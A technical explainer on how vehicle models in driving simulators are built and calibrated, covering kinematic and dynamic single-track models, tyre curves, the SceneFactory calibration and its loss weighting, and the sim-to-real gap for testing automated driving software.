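# Calibrated vehicle models and the sim-to-real gap in driving simulators used to test AI

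## What the vehicle model does inside a driving simulator

A driving simulator is a computer program that reproduces a car and its surroundings. Developers of automated driving software use simulators to train the software, compare versions of it, and stage situations too dangerous or too rare to arrange on a public road. The program includes a road layout, other traffic, and sometimes weather and rendered camera images. It also includes a vehicle model, which is a set of equations or a physics-engine object that turns steering, throttle and brake commands into the motion of the car under test.

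No vehicle model moves exactly like a real car. Tyres deform, bodies lean, steering linkages flex, and a program that computes all of this runs slowly. Engineers therefore choose simpler equations and adjust their parameters to match measurements of a real car or the output of a more detailed simulation. This adjustment is called calibration, or system identification. The remaining mismatch contributes to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens with the real car in the same situation. Unrealistic traffic and camera images also widen the gap, but errors in the car's motion affect every test because every command from the driving software passes through the vehicle model.

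### One step of the loop

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which the driving AI is a policy, a learned function from observations to driving commands. Thirty times per simulated second, the policy receives 1,929 numbers that encode the position of the car's goal, the car's velocity, up to 350 nearby points on the road and up to 24 nearby vehicles. It returns three numbers, for throttle, steering and brake. The physics engine holds these commands constant while it advances the car four times, by 1/120 of a second each time. The program then checks whether the car has hit something, crossed a road edge or reached its goal, and rebuilds the 1,929 numbers from the new positions for the policy's next step. In a simulator with cameras or lidar, the program also renders what the sensors would detect from the car's new position.

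Some simulators put another component between the AI and the car. In nuPlan, a benchmark with more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving, the AI outputs a planned trajectory instead of pedal and steering commands. As Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, explain, a linear quadratic regulator (a feedback controller that trades tracking error against control effort) works out the commands that follow the plan, and a simple vehicle model carries them out. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, write the whole step as

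$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{C}(\pi(m, x)),$$

where $m$ is the map, $x$ the recent history of all the vehicles, $\pi$ the planner, $\mathcal{C}$ the controller together with the car it drives, and $s_{t+1}$ the car's next state. nuPlan-R repeats this ten times a second.

The model computes each step from the state that the previous step produced, so errors carry over. Suppose a model turns the car 0.01 radians per second too fast at 20 m/s. After one second the car is 10 cm to the side of where it should be. After five seconds it is 2.5 m off, because the heading error grows in proportion to time and the sideways error grows with the square of time.

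That is the open-loop case, in which the simulator replays a fixed list of commands. In closed loop the policy sees the shifted car and responds to it, so the error also changes the commands. For small errors the process looks like this:

$$e_{t+1} \approx (A + BK)\,e_t + d_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the difference between the simulated and the real state, and $d_t$ is the new error that the vehicle model adds in one step. $A$ and $B$ measure how much the next state depends on the current state and on the command, and $K$ measures how strongly the policy changes its command when the state changes. In open loop, $K$ is zero. A policy that steers steadily back to the lane centre makes $A + BK$ shrink old errors, and the car settles at a small offset. The test can then look fine even though the policy is steering harder or softer than it would need to on a road. A policy that is oversensitive or reacts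 late can make $A + BK$ amplify errors. The formula leaves out sudden jumps. A car that reaches a junction half a second late meets a different gap in the traffic, the other drivers respond differently, and from then on the simulated and real drives have little in common.

This makes it hard to predict closed-loop behaviour from an open-loop score. Bouzidi and colleagues found the same problem in a different component, the models that predict where other road users will go. When they tested several of these predictors in nuPlan, better open-loop accuracy did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, the driving was as good or better with a predictor that had 86% fewer parameters.

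### The kinematic bicycle model

The simplest vehicle model in common use merges the two wheels of each axle into one and assumes that neither wheel ever slips sideways. The car then rolls along the arc that its front wheel points it into. Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, give its equations for a car at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\psi$, speed $v$, front-wheel steering angle $\delta$, wheelbase $l$, and a distance $l_r$ from the centre of gravity to the rear axle:

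$$\dot x = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot y = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{l}\cos\beta\,\tan\delta$$

$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l}\tan\delta\right)$$

The angle $\beta$ is the direction the centre of gravity travels relative to the direction the car points. For small steering angles, the curvature of the path (one divided by the turning radius) is $\delta/l$.

The kinematic model needs two lengths, which can be measured with a tape, and it behaves well at parking speed and at standstill. But the curvature of its path does not depend on speed, so the same steering angle gives the same arc at 5 m/s and at 30 m/s. The model also leaves out mass, tyres and road surface. SceneFactory includes a kinematic model as an alternative to its physics engine, with a wheelbase of 2.6 m and a steering limit of 30 degrees. At full lock, that car turns with a radius of 4.5 m. The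 equations allow this turn even at 20 m/s, where it would need a sideways acceleration of about nine times gravity.

### The dynamic single-track model

A rolling tyre produces a sideways force when it points slightly away from the direction in which it is travelling. The angle between the two directions is the slip angle, $\alpha$. While the angle is small the force grows in proportion to it, and the ratio is the cornering stiffness $C$, in newtons per radian. The dynamic single-track model keeps one wheel per axle and adds these forces. With forward velocity $v_x$, sideways velocity $v_y$ and yaw rate $\omega$ (the speed at which the heading changes), the slip angles at the front and rear are, in the small-angle form that Villanueva Domingo (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Modeling*, uses,

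$$\alpha_f = \delta - \frac{v_y + l_f\,\omega}{v_x}, \qquad \alpha_r = -\frac{v_y - l_r\,\omega}{v_x}.$$

Newton's second law, once for sideways motion and once for rotation, gives the rest:

$$m(\dot v_y + v_x\omega) = C_f\alpha_f + C_r\alpha_r, \qquad I_z\dot\omega = l_f C_f\alpha_f - l_r C_r\alpha_r$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $I_z$ the resistance to rotation about the vertical axis, and $l_f$ and $l_r$ the distances from the centre of gravity to the two axles. The slip angles have $v_x$ in the denominator, so the equations break down near standstill. Aertssen and colleagues avoid this by never dividing by less than 3 m/s.

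In a steady turn $\dot v_y$ and $\dot\omega$ are zero. The rotation equation then forces the axles to share the cornering force in the same proportion as they share the car's weight, and subtracting one slip angle from the other gives $\delta = l\kappa + \alpha_f - \alpha_r$, with $\kappa$ the curvature. Combining the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{l + K v^2}, \qquad K = \frac{m}{l}\left(\frac{l_r}{C_f} - \frac{l_f}{C_r}\right)$$

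If $K$ is zero, this is the kinematic result. If $K$ is positive, the front tyres slip more than the rear ones and the car understeers, meaning it turns less than expected from its geometry.

The effect can be calculated for an ordinary family car, the 2011 Nissan Leaf that Aertssen and colleagues measured. It has a mass of 1590 kg with its driver and a wheelbase of 2.7 m, and its centre of gravity is 1.176 m behind the front axle and 1.524 m ahead of the rear one. The axle cornering stiffnesses are 70,000 N/rad at the front and 106,000 N/rad at the rear. The front axle carries more of the weight but has less cornering stiffness, so its slip angle in a steady turn is almost twice that of the rear. These values give $K \approx 0.0063$ radians per m/s² of sideways acceleration. The following table is for a steering angle of 0.02 radians at the front wheels, which is about 20 degrees at the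 steering wheel.

| Speed | Turning radius, kinematic | Turning radius, dynamic single-track | Curvature relative to kinematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 135 m | 143 m | 94% |
| 10 m/s | 135 m | 166 m | 81% |
| 20 m/s | 135 m | 261 m | 52% |
| 30 m/s | 135 m | 418 m | 32% |

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the sideways acceleration is only about 1.5 m/s², and the tyres stay well inside the range where force is proportional to slip. Yet if both cars held their arcs from the same starting point, they would be 0.7 m apart after one second and nearly 3 m apart after two. To follow the 135 m curve at that speed, the driver of the Leaf has to turn the wheel almost twice as far as the kinematic model predicts. On the test track, the kinematic model also predicted tighter circles than the car drove.

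Aertssen and colleagues estimated the cornering stiffnesses from driving data. They calculated the force on each axle from the measured motion, plotted it against slip angle, and took the slope for angles up to two degrees. They also tested the tyres alone on a laboratory rig, where the front pair measured roughly 164,000 N/rad, more than double the 70,000 N/rad for the same axle on the car. A value fitted on the road also includes the effects of flex in the steering system and the small steering motions that occur as the body rolls. The "tyre stiffness" in a calibrated model is therefore a property of the car's whole front end, and a value copied from a tyre data sheet can be wrong by a factor of two.

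### The friction limit and the tyre curve

A straight line relating force to slip cannot go on for ever. The friction coefficient $\mu$ is the largest force a tyre can produce divided by the load on it, so a car without aerodynamic downforce cannot accelerate in any direction by more than about $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². A turn of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs an acceleration of $v^2/r$, and so, as Villanueva Domingo notes, the tightest possible turn has a radius of $v^2/(\mu g)$. At 20 m/s this is 41 m when $\mu$ is 1 and 82 m when it is 0.5. Braking and cornering draw on the same budget. To a first approximation

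$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g,$$

so with $\mu = 1$ a car that is cornering at 6 m/s² has about 7.8 m/s² left for braking, instead of 9.8.

The usual way to build the limit into a simulator is a tyre curve that rises in proportion to slip and then flattens. The best known is the Magic Formula of the Dutch tyre researcher Hans Pacejka:

$$F_y = D\sin\!\big(C_s\arctan(B\alpha - E(B\alpha - \arctan B\alpha))\big)$$

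In the Magic Formula, $D$ is the peak force, equal to $\mu$ times the load on the tyre. The product $B C_s D$ is the slope at zero slip, which is the cornering stiffness of a single tyre. $C_s$ and $E$ set the shape of the curve where it bends and after the peak. The formula is jokingly called "magic" because it has no derivation, and it is used only because it fits measured tyres well. With the Leaf's front-tyre parameters, scaled to match the car and at the tyre's nominal load of 4,250 N, the Magic Formula and the linear model nearly agree at a slip angle of 2 degrees (about 1,180 N against 1,210 N). At 5 degrees the linear force is about 17% too high. At 10 degrees it is roughly 6,060 N, well above both the Magic Formula's 3,730 N and the 4,335 N that friction allows.

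Because $D$ depends on load, a model with a tyre curve also has to track how load moves between the wheels. Braking at 5 m/s² shifts about 1,300 N of the Leaf's weight forward, which takes almost a fifth of the load off the rear axle and reduces its grip accordingly. This is why braking can make an understeering car's tail slide. In *PCARNN–DCBF*, Yu and Scheidegger (2025) list load transfer, additional body movements, and the interaction between braking and cornering forces as the effects that a dynamic single-track model omits. They judge the model adequate for gentle to moderate cornering but unreliable at higher speeds and in abrupt manoeuvres.

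A multibody model captures these effects by simulating the vehicle's parts. The chassis, each wheel and each suspension unit have their own motion, every tyre has its own load and slip, and a solver computes the forces that hold the assembly together. This adds many more parameters to identify, and they depend on one another. Villanueva Domingo points out that cornering stiffness and friction coefficient come from the same rubber on the same road, so a modeller who sets them independently can create a tyre that could not exist.

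A multibody car can also have an unrealistic tyre model. In PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, the tyre model calculates forces from slip, load and friction, and a developer can replace a crude version with a Pacejka one without changing the rest of the car. SceneFactory's own car has wheels and suspension but approximates the slip-angle forces with damping terms on the chassis. To judge how a simulated car will corner, one therefore needs to know which tyre model it uses, not just that it runs on a physics engine.

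### Which simulators use which model

The simulators that researchers use for large-scale training mostly use kinematic models. GPUDrive, which runs many traffic scenes in parallel on a graphics processor, uses a kinematic bicycle model. Waymax, the simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, is also kinematic. nuPlan uses a kinematic bicycle model behind a tracking controller. The bicycle equations prevent the car from sliding sideways into a parking space, but on their own they don't prevent it from taking a bend faster than its tyres could hold. Bouzidi and colleagues' claim that nuPlan's arrangement stops the car from following physically impossible trajectories is therefore true only as far as geometry goes.

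MetaDrive and CARLA use rigid-body physics engines. MetaDrive uses the open-source engine Bullet. CARLA, probably the most widely used open simulator for driving research, uses PhysX or Chaos depending on the version. The older 0.9 series runs on Unreal Engine 4 with PhysX vehicles, and it was still receiving updates when CARLA (2025) released version 0.9.16. The newer series began with CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024), which moved every vehicle to Chaos, the physics engine of Unreal Engine 5, and made suspension behaviour more detailed. The current release, 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, according to CARLA's documentation. It is recent; TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced its contribution to the release in mid-November. A policy tested "in CARLA" may therefore have driven on either physics engine, and parameters fitted to one are not necessarily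 right for the other.

The tyre model inside Chaos is harder to identify. A developer's forum post, *chaos vehicle dynamics tire model*, describes an attempt to replace the default friction code in Unreal Engine 5.5 with a Magic Formula. This suggests that the default code uses something else, though one user's post is weak evidence. According to CARLA's changelog, a newer function lets testers read the sideways and lengthwise slip that Chaos computes for each wheel.

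Users can connect an external solver for higher fidelity. CARLA's *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020) presents version 0.9.11, which added a beta link to CarSim, a commercial vehicle-dynamics program. CARLA's documentation for a later 0.9 version also covers Chrono, an open-source multibody engine.

People accept the kinematic model's errors because it is fast to compute. Zhu and colleagues collected throughput figures, counting one step each time the software advances one controlled car by one tick.

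| Simulator | Vehicle model | Controlled-car steps per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | Kinematic | 64,000,000 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| GPUDrive, in training | Kinematic bicycle | 200,000–500,000 | One A100 |
| SceneFactory | Multibody (PhysX) | 19,250 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| MetaDrive | Rigid body (Bullet) | 1,390 | Machine with an RTX PRO 6000; physics on the CPU |

The Waymax figure should be discounted because Zhu and colleagues measured it with a scripted car at constant speed, while the SceneFactory figure includes a neural network choosing actions and learning at the same time. They acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. Physics also accounts for only part of the computing time. An older version of their pipeline, which used PhysX without batching on the graphics processor, ran at about 150 to 175 steps per second. With 1,024 cars, each step took 5.7 seconds.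 The physics solver took about half of that, and most of the rest went on Python code that handled the cars one at a time. Batching both parts cut the time per step to 0.135 seconds.

Even with those caveats, the difference in speed limits how much training a research group can do. Zhu and colleagues trained their main driving policy for 157 million steps, which takes a little over two hours at SceneFactory's rate, about thirteen minutes at the lower GPUDrive figure, and more than thirty hours at MetaDrive's. Training runs have meanwhile come to use many more steps. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that their open-source training system runs 10.5 million steps per second on eight graphics processors. At that rate, those 157 million steps would take fifteen seconds.

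## The reference, the manoeuvres and the error terms

SceneFactory is fast because a graphics processor can copy its car thousands of times and update all the copies in one batch. Isaac Sim, the NVIDIA robotics simulator underneath SceneFactory, includes a more detailed car, the PhysX Vehicle, which has a tyre model, a drivetrain and a suspension. But the engine keeps this vehicle's internal state outside the shared arrays that let a program read and command every object at once, so a program has to query each car in turn. The tool that clones whole scenes on the graphics processor also cannot clone this vehicle. The older pipeline that ran at only 150 to 175 steps per second used the PhysX Vehicle.

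Zhu and colleagues therefore used the built-in vehicle as the reference and adjusted a simpler model until it moved similarly. The simpler model is an 1,800 kg box on a 2.6 m wheelbase with ten joints. Four let the wheels move up and down, two turn the front wheels, and four let the wheels spin. Its twenty free parameters cover the drive, brake and steering torques, the gains and limits of the steering controller, suspension stiffness and damping, wheel mass and inertia, the position of the centre of mass, the two damping terms that stand in for tyre slip, and friction scales for three road surfaces.

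A simulated teacher is convenient to copy because it repeats a manoeuvre exactly, its outputs contain no sensor noise, and both cars can start from the same state and receive the same commands. It also doesn't require a test track. But the student cannot become more realistic than the teacher. If the teacher needs 10% too much road to stop, a perfectly calibrated student will too. Zhu and colleagues describe the teacher's tyre model as validated, but they do not compare the teacher with a real car. They also warn that the fitted parameters absorb artefacts of the 120 Hz time step, so anyone who changes the step has to calibrate again.

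Masoni, Palermo and colleagues (2025), in *On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning*, computed fast laps for drivers in a moving-base simulator in Milan. The simulator's multibody car, with 14 degrees of freedom, took too long to compute for their planner, so they used a single-track model as the student. When they copied over the mass, yaw inertia and wheelbase and gave both models the same inputs, the responses differed noticeably at high sideways acceleration. They then refitted the student's tyres, with eight Magic Formula coefficients per axle, to match the sideways force on each axle, whereas SceneFactory's calibration compares the motion of the two cars. Masoni and colleagues' teacher is also more closely tied to a physical vehicle, because its dimensions, inertias and tyre data come from measurements of a real car.

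### Measuring a real car

When the reference is a real car, each parameter needs its own measurement, and some measurements need correcting before use. Aertssen and colleagues took the following steps for their Nissan Leaf.

| Quantity | How they obtained it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, and position of the centre of gravity along the car | Put a scale under each wheel | 1590 kg; 1.176 m behind the front axle |
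| Height of the centre of gravity | Lifted the front axle to several angles and recorded how much load moved to the rear | 0.443 m |
| Steering ratio | Stood the front wheels on turntables and turned the steering wheel in steps of about 45° | 17.3 |
| Steering offset | Shifted the steering signal until the simulated yaw rate matched straight-line driving | −2.7° at the steering wheel |
| Yaw inertia | Took it from another group's paper on a comparable Leaf | 2925 kg m² |
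| Cornering stiffness of each axle | Regression on driving data | 70,000 and 106,000 N/rad |
| Tyre curve | Tested single tyres on a laboratory rig | Magic Formula coefficients |

The small corrections matter. The 2.7-degree offset at the steering wheel is only 0.16 degrees at the front wheels, but if uncorrected, it would put the simulated Leaf about 2 m to one side after five seconds at 16 m/s.

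They recorded the car's motion with a unit behind the front seats that combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors and locates the car to about a centimetre. The unit sat 0.4 m behind the centre of gravity, and in a turn the car's sideways velocity differs between those two points. On the 23-metre circle they drove, this changes the slip angle by one degree. The regression uses slip angles only up to two degrees, so they had to convert every velocity to the centre of gravity first. The steering angle came from the car's diagnostic port through a separate logger with its own clock. To find the time difference, they also sent some of the positioning unit's signals to that logger and overlaid the two copies.

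The regression needs a force for each axle, and the car has no force sensor. The force balance of the single-track model supplies it:

$$F_f = \frac{l_r\, m\, a_y + I_z\,\dot\omega}{l}, \qquad F_r = m\,a_y - F_f$$

where $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration. Aertssen and colleagues discarded samples at low speed, samples from nearly straight driving, and anything above 4 m/s². For the front axle the two-degree limit is the stricter one. In a steady turn the Leaf's front tyres pass it at about 2.7 m/s², so the front stiffness describes fairly gentle cornering.

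For the tyre curve they used the university's flat-plank machine, which holds a tyre at a fixed slip angle and records the steady sideways force. They tested at loads of 3,300, 4,250 and 5,200 N, fitted the curve at the nominal load, and then fitted how it changes with load. To match the rig results to the road, they multiplied each tyre's stiffness by a correction factor of 0.42 for the front and 0.96 for the rear. The rear tyres therefore behave almost the same on the car as on the rig, and the large gap between rig and road is almost entirely at the steered front axle. This fits the explanation that the steering system flexes under load.

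Aertssen and colleagues did not correct the peak of the tyre curve in the same way. They assumed that the test track offered the same friction as the rig. At 6 m/s², the model with the full tyre curve predicted the car's position less accurately than the model that used a straight line instead.

### What each manoeuvre pins down

A manoeuvre determines a parameter only if changing that parameter changes the motion in a way that no other parameter could. Zhu and colleagues had the teacher drive 139 scripted manoeuvres and recorded its position, yaw (heading), speed, yaw rate, wheel speeds and steering angles 60 times a second.

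| Group | Runs | What the car does | Pins down | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | 17 | Throttle from 10% to 100%, a range of braking levels, gradual ramps | Torque relative to mass | Brake split between axles; wheel mass; all steering behaviour |
| Lateral | 64 | Sudden steering steps and constant-radius turns, left and right, at four throttle levels | Understeer, speed of turn-in | Front and rear stiffness separately, if only the steady part counts |
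| Combined | 18 | Braking while turning | How braking reduces cornering grip | Which of several effects caused an error |
| Frequency response | 39 | Sinusoidal steering, including sweeps from slow to fast | Delay and damping | Friction limit, if the steering stays gentle |
| Surface transition | 1 | Crosses dry asphalt, wet asphalt and gravel | Friction scales, if the tyres reach their limit | Any surface in between |

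The straight-line runs show how hard the car accelerates and brakes, which depends on torque divided by mass. Zhu and colleagues hold the chassis at 1,800 kg but let the wheel mass vary, and their fit gave 37.5 kg per wheel. If the wheels are treated as solid discs, making each one 10 kg lighter and reducing the drive and brake torques by 3% would produce the same speed trace.

The split between front and rear brakes has the same problem. Until a wheel locks, the stopping distance depends only on the total torque. The fitted values are close to even, at 1,090 N·m at the front and 981 N·m at the rear. A 60:40 split would fit the straight-line stopping distances equally well.

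Cars that stop in the same distance can still differ on other measurements. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for the vehicle motion in AI-generated driving videos, contains braking runs from CarSim. At the same speed and on the same road, different types of vehicle stopped in similar distances, but their peak pitch angles (how far the nose dips) differed clearly and consistently.

None of the signals in SceneFactory's calibration measures pitch, roll or body height, so the calibration did little to push the suspension stiffness towards a realistic value. The fitted stiffness is 1,081 N/m, whereas the springs of an ordinary car are in the tens of thousands. Each corner of the student carries about 4,400 N, so a spring that soft would sag by about four metres. Something else must hold the car up, most likely the end stops of the suspension joints, and in that case the student drives as if it had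 almost no suspension.

#### Steady circles and steering steps

Driving in a steady circle is the classic test-track manoeuvre for cornering. The driver holds a constant radius, raises the speed in stages, and records how much extra steering the car needs. In the single-track model, this measures only the understeer constant $K$. Because $K$ depends on the stiffnesses of both axles, many pairs of stiffnesses give the same value. The Leaf's 70,000 and 106,000 N/rad give $K = 0.0063$, as do 90,000 and 188,000 N/rad. At any given speed and steering angle, cars with these two pairs would drive the same circle. Their bodies would differ only in their angle to the direction of travel, by about 0.65 degrees at 4 m/s². Aertssen and colleagues could separate the axle stiffnesses because their instruments measured that angle.

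A sudden steering step separates the two cars without such an instrument. At the first moment the car is not yet sliding or rotating, so only the front tyres push, and

$$\dot v_y = \frac{C_f\,\delta}{m}, \qquad \dot\omega = \frac{l_f\,C_f\,\delta}{I_z}.$$

For a steering step of 0.02 radians, the real Leaf would start with a sideways acceleration of 0.88 m/s², and its double with the stiffer tyres would start with 1.13 m/s². If the mass is known, the first equation gives the front stiffness, and the second then gives the yaw inertia. Driving in a steady circle gives no information about yaw inertia, because $\dot\omega$ is zero.

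In practice, a steering system takes time to move and tyres must roll a short distance before they build up force, so the start of the vehicle's response is blurred. A slow steering actuator and a large yaw inertia both delay the turn. The recorded steering angle can be used to distinguish them, so it is worth including in a loss. In SceneFactory, the fitted controller gains imply a steering delay of about 0.06 seconds. With these gains, the controller applies at most 828 N·m in a full-lock step from straight ahead, well below the fitted torque limit of 1,200 N·m. Such steps cannot determine the limit, because they would look the same if it were 2,000 N·m.

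#### Sine steering and braking in a turn

Sinusoidal steering shows how the car's response shrinks and lags as the steering gets faster, which depends on inertia and damping. SceneFactory's fitted coefficient for yaw damping is puzzlingly low, at 10.6 N·m·s/rad. On a box of the student's size and mass, that damping alone would take almost five minutes to slow a spin to a third of its initial rate. In the linear model of the Leaf at 20 m/s, the tyres supply about 17,000 N·m·s/rad. Unless the printed unit is wrong, the fitted term has almost no effect, and the stabilising comes from friction between the wheels and the ground.

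The sine with dwell is a harsher test, and US rules on electronic stability control use it. A steering robot makes one sine movement at 0.7 cycles per second, pausing for half a second at the second peak, while the car coasts from 80 km/h. The pause keeps the car turning hard after a rapid reversal, when the rear tyres are most likely to lose grip. How quickly the car stops rotating afterwards depends on the tyre curve near and beyond its peak. Zhu and colleagues list ordinary sines and frequency sweeps but no manoeuvre with a dwell, and their student model has no tyre curve to fit anyway.

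The same limitation affects the 18 combined runs. Braking in a turn reduces a real car's cornering grip, but the student's sideways damping force is proportional to sideways speed whether or not the car is braking. Its wheel contacts have a friction limit, but the damping coefficient can only be a compromise between turns with and without braking.

SceneFactory's manoeuvres also differ from the test-track versions by fixing the throttle. On a test track, the driver or a robot controls the speed. With a fixed throttle, a student that accelerates slightly too fast enters the turn at the wrong speed, so an engine error causes a cornering error. Aertssen and colleagues fed the measured changes in speed into each model, so their comparison mainly tests the steering response.

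### The loss

The calibration needs a single number to minimise. Zhu and colleagues add up squared differences between student ("stu") and teacher ("ref"):

$$\mathcal L = \sum_k w_k\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x^{\text{stu}}_{k,t}-x^{\text{ref}}_{k,t}\right)^2 + 1.5\,\left\lVert \mathbf p^{\text{stu}}_T-\mathbf p^{\text{ref}}_T\right\rVert^2 + 0.75\,\left(s^{\text{stu}}_T-s^{\text{ref}}_T\right)^2$$

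The index $k$ runs over six recorded signals, $w_k$ is the weight of each, and $T$ is the number of frames. The last two terms compare position $\mathbf p$ and speed $s$ in the final frame only.

The weight on position is two and a half times the weight on yaw, but the two weights multiply quantities in different units, so the terms' actual contributions are in a very different ratio. Zhu and colleagues do not state the units, so the table below assumes metres, radians and seconds, and a wheel radius of 0.33 m. It gives each term's contribution for two simple errors in a five-second run at 20 m/s. The student either turns 0.01 radians per second too fast or drives 0.5 m/s too fast. Either error leaves it 2.5 m from the teacher at the end of the run.

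| Term | Weight | Turns too fast | Drives too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.08 |
| Yaw | 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Speed | 0.35 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Yaw rate | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Wheel speed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Steering angle | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Final position | 1.5 | 9.38 | 9.38 |
| Final speed | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the first case the car's only error is in its rotation, but the two terms that measure rotation make up about one part in 30,000 of the loss. They would make up 10% if angles were in degrees instead of radians. In the second case the position terms make up 97% of the loss.

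A loss like this is defensible because position decides whether a car hits something, and steady errors in yaw or speed eventually affect position. But errors that average out barely change it. If the student's nose swings back and forth once a second, with a yaw-rate error of 0.1 radians per second and no change in average heading, the loss rises by about 0.005. The steady error in the table is a tenth as large but adds about 2,000 times as much to the loss. The 39 frequency-response runs are meant to capture this kind of difference.

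Long runs also outweigh short ones. Stretching the turn in the first example from five seconds to ten multiplies the position terms by sixteen.

Wheel speed has the smallest weight, 0.05, but can produce the largest term. At 20 m/s a rolling wheel turns at about 60 radians per second, so if the teacher locks its wheels under braking and the student does not, the squared error in those frames is about 3,600. After weighting and averaging over the run, wheels that stay locked for a tenth of the run still add about 18, which is more than the sum of all the terms in either column of the table.

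#### Normalised and capped errors

Chen, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Executable Physics*, avoid the problem of units by dividing each error by a fixed yardstick. Their subject is a four-legged robot, and they adjust the friction and softness of simulated ground until the robot moves as it did in recordings. Their error for one recording is

$$D = \sum_j \lambda_j \min\!\left(\frac{d_j}{\kappa_j},\, 4\right), \qquad \sum_j \lambda_j = 1.$$

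Here $d_j$ is the difference in one kind of response, and $\kappa_j$ is the difference that counts as one unit. The terms cover the path over the ground, forward velocity, yaw and yaw rate, vertical shaking, and roll and pitch. With the weights $\lambda_j$ adding up to one, $D$ cannot exceed 4.

The turning error from the table shows what normalising does. Dividing by yardsticks of 0.5 m, 0.05 radians and 0.05 radians per second, chosen only for illustration, turns the student's typical errors over the run into 2.2 units in position, 0.6 in yaw and 0.2 in yaw rate. With equal weights, rotation now makes up about a quarter of the total.

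The cap limits the effect of outliers. If a simulated robot falls over in one recording, its path error might be several metres, and in a sum of squares this one recording could outweigh dozens of good ones. With the cap, it adds at most 4. But very bad candidates all receive the same score, so the search cannot rank them.

Normalising still requires a judgement about which errors matter, because halving an error's yardstick has the same effect as doubling its weight, as long as the error stays under the cap. Chen and colleagues publish neither the yardsticks nor the weights, so a reader cannot work out which response affects their calibration most. Their error terms do include the body motions that SceneFactory's loss leaves out.

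A third option is to keep different errors separate. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating driving videos of road hazards, calibrates a simplified car to CarSim in stages, with a separate error measure for each group of parameters. The tyre's slip stiffness is fitted to the slip of each wheel, the braking force to speed and stopping distance on a flat road, and the pitch settings to the pitch of the body. SceneFactory also calibrates in stages, but uses the same loss in each one. A separate pitch error would have given SceneFactory a target for fitting its suspension stiffness.

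### Which manoeuvres and terms matter

Zhu and colleagues do not report repeating the calibration with a group of manoeuvres or a loss term removed. If the angles are in radians, the arithmetic above suggests that removing the yaw and yaw-rate terms would hardly change the fitted car. The evidence on manoeuvres is better, although it comes from tyre fitting and robots.

#### How hard the tyres have to work

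Goblirsch, Ruhland and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data*, tested how much tyre slip a set of data must contain. They generated noisy points from a Magic Formula curve with known parameters, then refitted the curve to data cut off at different levels of slip, where 100% means the tyre is fully sliding. Each fit used the same number of points. With data up to 2% slip, the fitted curve far overshot the true peak. With data up to 8%, which just reached the peak, the fit was good up to that point but wrong for a sliding tyre. The peak parameter $D$ became accurate as soon as the data included the peak, but the other three parameters needed data up to about 50% slip.

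The first failure follows from the formula. At small slip the force depends only on the product $B C_s D$, so gentle driving determines one number, but the curve needs four parameters. The exact thresholds apply to the curve that Goblirsch and colleagues chose, and they note that other parameters would shift the thresholds.

They then fitted tyre curves to three runs by an autonomous race car in Abu Dhabi, using an optical sensor to measure the car's sideways motion. The car understeered, so the front tyres slipped more than the rear ones, and the fit was more certain at the front. Neither axle slid fully, and the curvature parameter $E$ remained highly uncertain on both. They recommend fixing $E$ from the literature or a test bench until harder driving supplies the data. Normal road driving produces less slip than racing, so it won't supply that data either.

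Something similar may have happened to Masoni and colleagues, with the axles swapped. Their simulated car is deliberately set up to oversteer, so its rear tyres run out of grip first. The fit put the rear axle's peak friction at 1.03, close to the 1.09 in the simulator's own tyre file, but the front axle's at 1.85. Goblirsch and colleagues give 0.7 to 1.3 as the normal range on a dry road, and up to 2 only for racing tyres. The fitted front curve follows the simulator's forces closely over the range the drivers used, but its peak is probably an extrapolation beyond that range.

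Zhu and colleagues argue that SceneFactory's 139 manoeuvres cover the full operating envelope because the throttle ranges from 10% to 100%. However, tyre behaviour depends on slip, not directly on the throttle command, and they do not report how much slip the teacher's tyres reached.

#### When a good match hides wrong parameters

Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, studied the opposite problem, in which plenty of vigorous motion still gives the wrong parameters. Their simplest example is an object that responds to a push $u$ with strength $\theta$ and resists motion with damping $\phi$. If the estimate of the damping is off by $\Delta\phi$, the best-fitting strength is off, on average, by

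$$\Delta\theta = \Delta\phi\,\frac{\sum_t u_t\,\dot x_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}.$$

Under a steady push, $u$ and the velocity $\dot x$ are both positive, so the sum in the numerator is large and the two errors cancel. If the push alternates between strong and weak, the sum shrinks and the errors no longer cancel. Shin and colleagues calibrated the model separately on each kind of motion. Each fit matched its own data almost down to the noise, but on a held-out run the model calibrated on the steady push made much larger errors, and its parameters were wrong.

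For systems with many parameters they use the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the recorded motion reacts to small changes in each parameter, relative to noise. The useful part for parameter $i$ is what remains after subtracting everything the other parameters could imitate:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\min_{c}\,\sum_t \Big\lVert g_{i,t} - \sum_{j\neq i} c_j\, g_{j,t} \Big\rVert^2$$

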